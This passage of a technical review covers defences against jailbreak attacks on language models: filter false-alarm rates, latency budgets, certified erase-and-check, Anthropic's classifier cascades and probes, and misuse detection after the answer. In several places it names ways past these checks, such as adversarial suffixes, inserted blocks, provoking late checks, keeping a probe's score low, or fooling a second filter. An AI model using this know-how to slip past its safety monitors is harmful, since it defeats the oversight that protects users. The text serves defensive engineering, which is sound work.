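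The false-alarm rate of about 5% follows from the accuracy figures that Ahmed and colleagues report. But they also report that none of 2,000 safe prompts scored above 0.027, which would mean no false alarms at the threshold of 0.25. The two results cannot describe the same prompts. At the 0.25 threshold, the filter also missed all 60 prompts from an attack that breaks up a harmful request and hides it in harmless-looking text. A threshold of 0.03 caught all 60, but Ahmed and colleagues chose it after seeing how those prompts scored.

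Average times can hide slow requests. *Persona Guardrail* reports a median latency of 19 to 25 milliseconds and a 90th percentile of 57 to 61, at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second. The 99th percentile passed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests per second. If 1% of checks are late, a service with a million requests a day has 10,000 late checks. If the service lets those prompts through unchecked, it loses any guarantee, and an attacker can try to make the checks late, for example by sending very long prompts. If it rejects them, it causes false alarms. If it waits for the verdict, it keeps the guarantee but exceeds the latency budget.

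*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) sets limits of 150 milliseconds for latency and 3% for the false-alarm rate. It reports a 95th-percentile latency of 118 milliseconds and a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The developers measured the false-alarm rate on the same data they used to choose the threshold, so the rate on new prompts may be higher.

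Wang and colleagues compared guardrails on security, speed and usefulness, using NVIDIA H800 processors. Most guardrails added no more than about half a second. A model that reasons about the prompt before deciding had the lowest attack success rate, reducing the average from 23.7% to 13.5%, but was one of the slowest. Another guardrail wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe prompts chosen to look dangerous. The first version of Prompt Guard had the best combined score, yet it let 59.7% of attacks through. No guardrail did best on every measure, and the combined score gives equal weight to five measures that a service may value differently.

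### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's successive filters show how far developers can reduce the computation a heuristic defence adds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It reports that the system used 23.7% more computation than the unprotected model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

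Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an older design with three newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted an attack as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computation relative to the older system | Real requests refused | Serious attacks found per million attempts |
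|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe in the last design is a weighted sum of internal values that the chat model already computes when processing and generating text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. If the older system still adds 23.7% to the model's computation, the new system adds about 0.8%.

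The evidence for the savings is much stronger than the evidence for better security. Testers found one serious attack on the final design in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found one or none about 48% of the time if the final design were exactly as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the oldest design. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears, because Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, not 0.38%.

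None of these designs has a certificate, and an attacker who keeps the probe's score low never faces the larger classifier.

### Running checks in parallel

If a service runs the *k* checks of erase-and-check in parallel on *p* processors, and each check takes *t* milliseconds, the delay is

$$T = t \times \lceil k/p \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The total computation is still *k* × *t*. A graphics processor can also handle several short texts as one batch, which often takes little longer than a single text, but the saving shrinks once the processor is fully occupied.

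Defending against suffixes can also take less computation. Most chat models process text from left to right, so the internal values at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text added after a request therefore cannot change the values at the request's last token, apart from rounding. If a probe flags that token in the plain request, it will also flag it when a suffix of any length follows. One forward pass then gives the same kind of guarantee as the full suffix check.

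To keep that guarantee, the developer must reject a prompt if the probe flags any token, and must not let a later check override the probe. Checking every token can cause more false alarms, so she would have to measure the false-alarm rate again. The argument fails for text inserted before or inside the request, and for DistilBERT, which reads in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores every token, but they claim no certificate, and the larger classifier in their system can override the probe.

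### Checking while the model answers

The chat model can start working on its answer while the checks run. If the model needs *T*ₘ milliseconds to produce its first token and the checks need *T*, the user waits an extra

$$\max(0,\; T - T_m)$$

milliseconds. With a model that takes 400 milliseconds, checks of 318 milliseconds add no delay, and checks of 1,533 milliseconds add about 1.1 seconds. In practice the saving is smaller if both compete for the same processors. The service also wastes the computation spent on answers to prompts that it then rejects.

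The service has to hold back the whole answer until the checks on the prompt finish. It also has to hold back actions, such as sending an email or running a program, because it may not be able to undo them. The guarantee is then the same as when the checks run first.

Wang and colleagues found that the same guardrail caused more delay when it checked answers than when it checked prompts, because it had to wait for the complete answer. Cunningham and colleagues instead check the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. Each batch has to be checked before the user sees it. A later alarm can stop the rest of the answer but cannot take back what the user has already read.

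A service can also check a conversation after the answer has gone out. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation just after it responds, reusing the computation from the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false positives. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that the assessment does not block anything. A false positive therefore leads to a review, but the user still gets the answer. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't count misuse that both missed.

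### A budget of 100 milliseconds

Suppose a service allows 100 milliseconds for filtering and each filter run takes 3 milliseconds, which is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' timings for DistilBERT on an A100. The service can then run 33 checks in sequence, one on the whole prompt and 32 to cover suffixes of up to 32 tokens.

The same budget is too small to cover one inserted block of arbitrary length, even if the prompt the service receives is only 14 tokens long. That prompt has 105 possible blocks to delete, so the full method needs 106 checks, which take 318 milliseconds. With 33 checks, the developer could cover blocks of up to two tokens. She could instead use RandEC to check the whole prompt and 32 of the 105 shortened versions. If the filter catches every plain request, this guarantees at least about a 30% chance of catching a single attempt.

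The table shows what happens when she adds processors. The last column assumes a million requests, all of the stated length.

| Attack and length of the received prompt | Checks | Time on one processor | Processors needed for 100 ms | Processor-hours per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix of up to 32 tokens, short prompt | 33 | 99 ms | 1 | 27.5 |
| One block of any length, 14 tokens | 106 | 318 ms | 4 | 88 |
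| One block of up to 20 tokens, 35 tokens | 511 | 1.5 s | 16 | 426 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, 1,000 tokens | 19,811 | 59 s | 601 | 16,500 |
| Up to two scattered tokens, 1,000 tokens | 500,501 | 25 minutes | 15,167 | 417,000 |

The full suffix check is practical for short prompts. A million requests a day would keep slightly more than one processor busy on average, although the service would need more at peak times. Parallel processing also makes the check for inserted blocks fast enough on short prompts. With 1,000 tokens, 601 processors would meet the deadline for a single request, but the daily traffic would need the equivalent of 688 processors running continuously.

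These figures are optimistic for long prompts because they assume that processing 1,000 tokens still takes 3 milliseconds. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model takes 19.3 milliseconds to process 512 tokens, so only five checks fit in the budget, enough to cover suffixes of up to four tokens. The larger model has time for only one check, so it covers no added tokens. Both models process at most 512 tokens at once, so Meta advises splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This works with erase-and-check if the same text always produces the same segments and the same verdict.

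Adding processors does not reduce false alarms. If nearly all of the million daily requests are safe, a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly block about 20,000 a day. Because the 2% comes from a small test, the true number could be from about 2,000 to 59,000. Anthropic's latest design refuses 0.05% of requests, which would be about 500 a day for this service, and some of those would be harmful.

The certificate guarantees only that the defence flags the prompt, so a service can make false alarms less disruptive without changing the certificate. For example, it could send flagged prompts to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, or ask a person to review them. If it lets another automatic filter clear flagged prompts, however, an attacker can get through by fooling that filter, and the guarantee no longer holds.

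### Matching the defence to the service

A developer should first identify the attacks that matter most to her service and how much harm a missed one could do. She can then check whether the full certified method fits the latency budget at the prompt lengths she receives. If the service only needs short inputs, as a search box does, a hard limit on prompt length may make certification fast enough.

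Whichever defence she chooses, for each request she should log the filter version, the threshold, the number of checks planned and completed, the delay and the verdict. Without the number of completed checks, she cannot tell whether the guarantee applied to a particular prompt. She should repeat the tests on harmful and safe prompts whenever the filter, the threshold or the chat model changes, or when traffic changes noticeably. The last column of the table lists what else each choice needs.

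| Attack and prompt length | Cost of a miss | Tolerance for false alarms | Choice | Guarantee retained | Also log and retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes, short prompts | High | About 2% | Full erase-and-check, plus a heuristic filter that can only reject | Flags every attack up to the erase length if the filter flags the plain request | Log late checks; retest detection of plain requests |
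| One inserted block, short prompts | High | About 2%, to be measured | Full erase-and-check on parallel processors | The same, for one block up to the erase length | Log failed processors; retest at the longest permitted prompt |
| Suffixes or one block, too little computation for the full check | Moderate | Up to about 2% | RandEC | Detection rate on plain requests times the share of versions checked, for one attempt | Log repeated and near-identical prompts; retest with several attempts |
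| A few replaced tokens, short prompts | High | Low | Heuristic filter on requests; randomised smoothing to audit it before release | None for the unsmoothed filter; about two tokens for the smoothed one, at a very low threshold | Log the audit's threshold and number of copies; repeat the audit for each new filter |
| Scattered tokens or inserted blocks, long prompts | High | Low | Probe and larger classifier on prompts and answers, with output held back until cleared | None | Log a sample of accepted exchanges; retest with adaptive attacks |
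| Rewording, translation or several turns, any length | High | Low | Classifier that reads the whole conversation, plus later review | None | Log whole conversations where privacy rules allow; retest with new attacks of each kind |
| Tampering with other people's inputs | Low, if errors are rare | Some unapproved answers | ProxC | Limit on false approvals, on average over inputs | Log the share approved; recalibrate on clean inputs when traffic changes |
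| Any attack, any length | Low | Very low | One small classifier, with its threshold set on the service's own traffic | None | Log user complaints and a sample of rejected prompts; retest the false-alarm rate |
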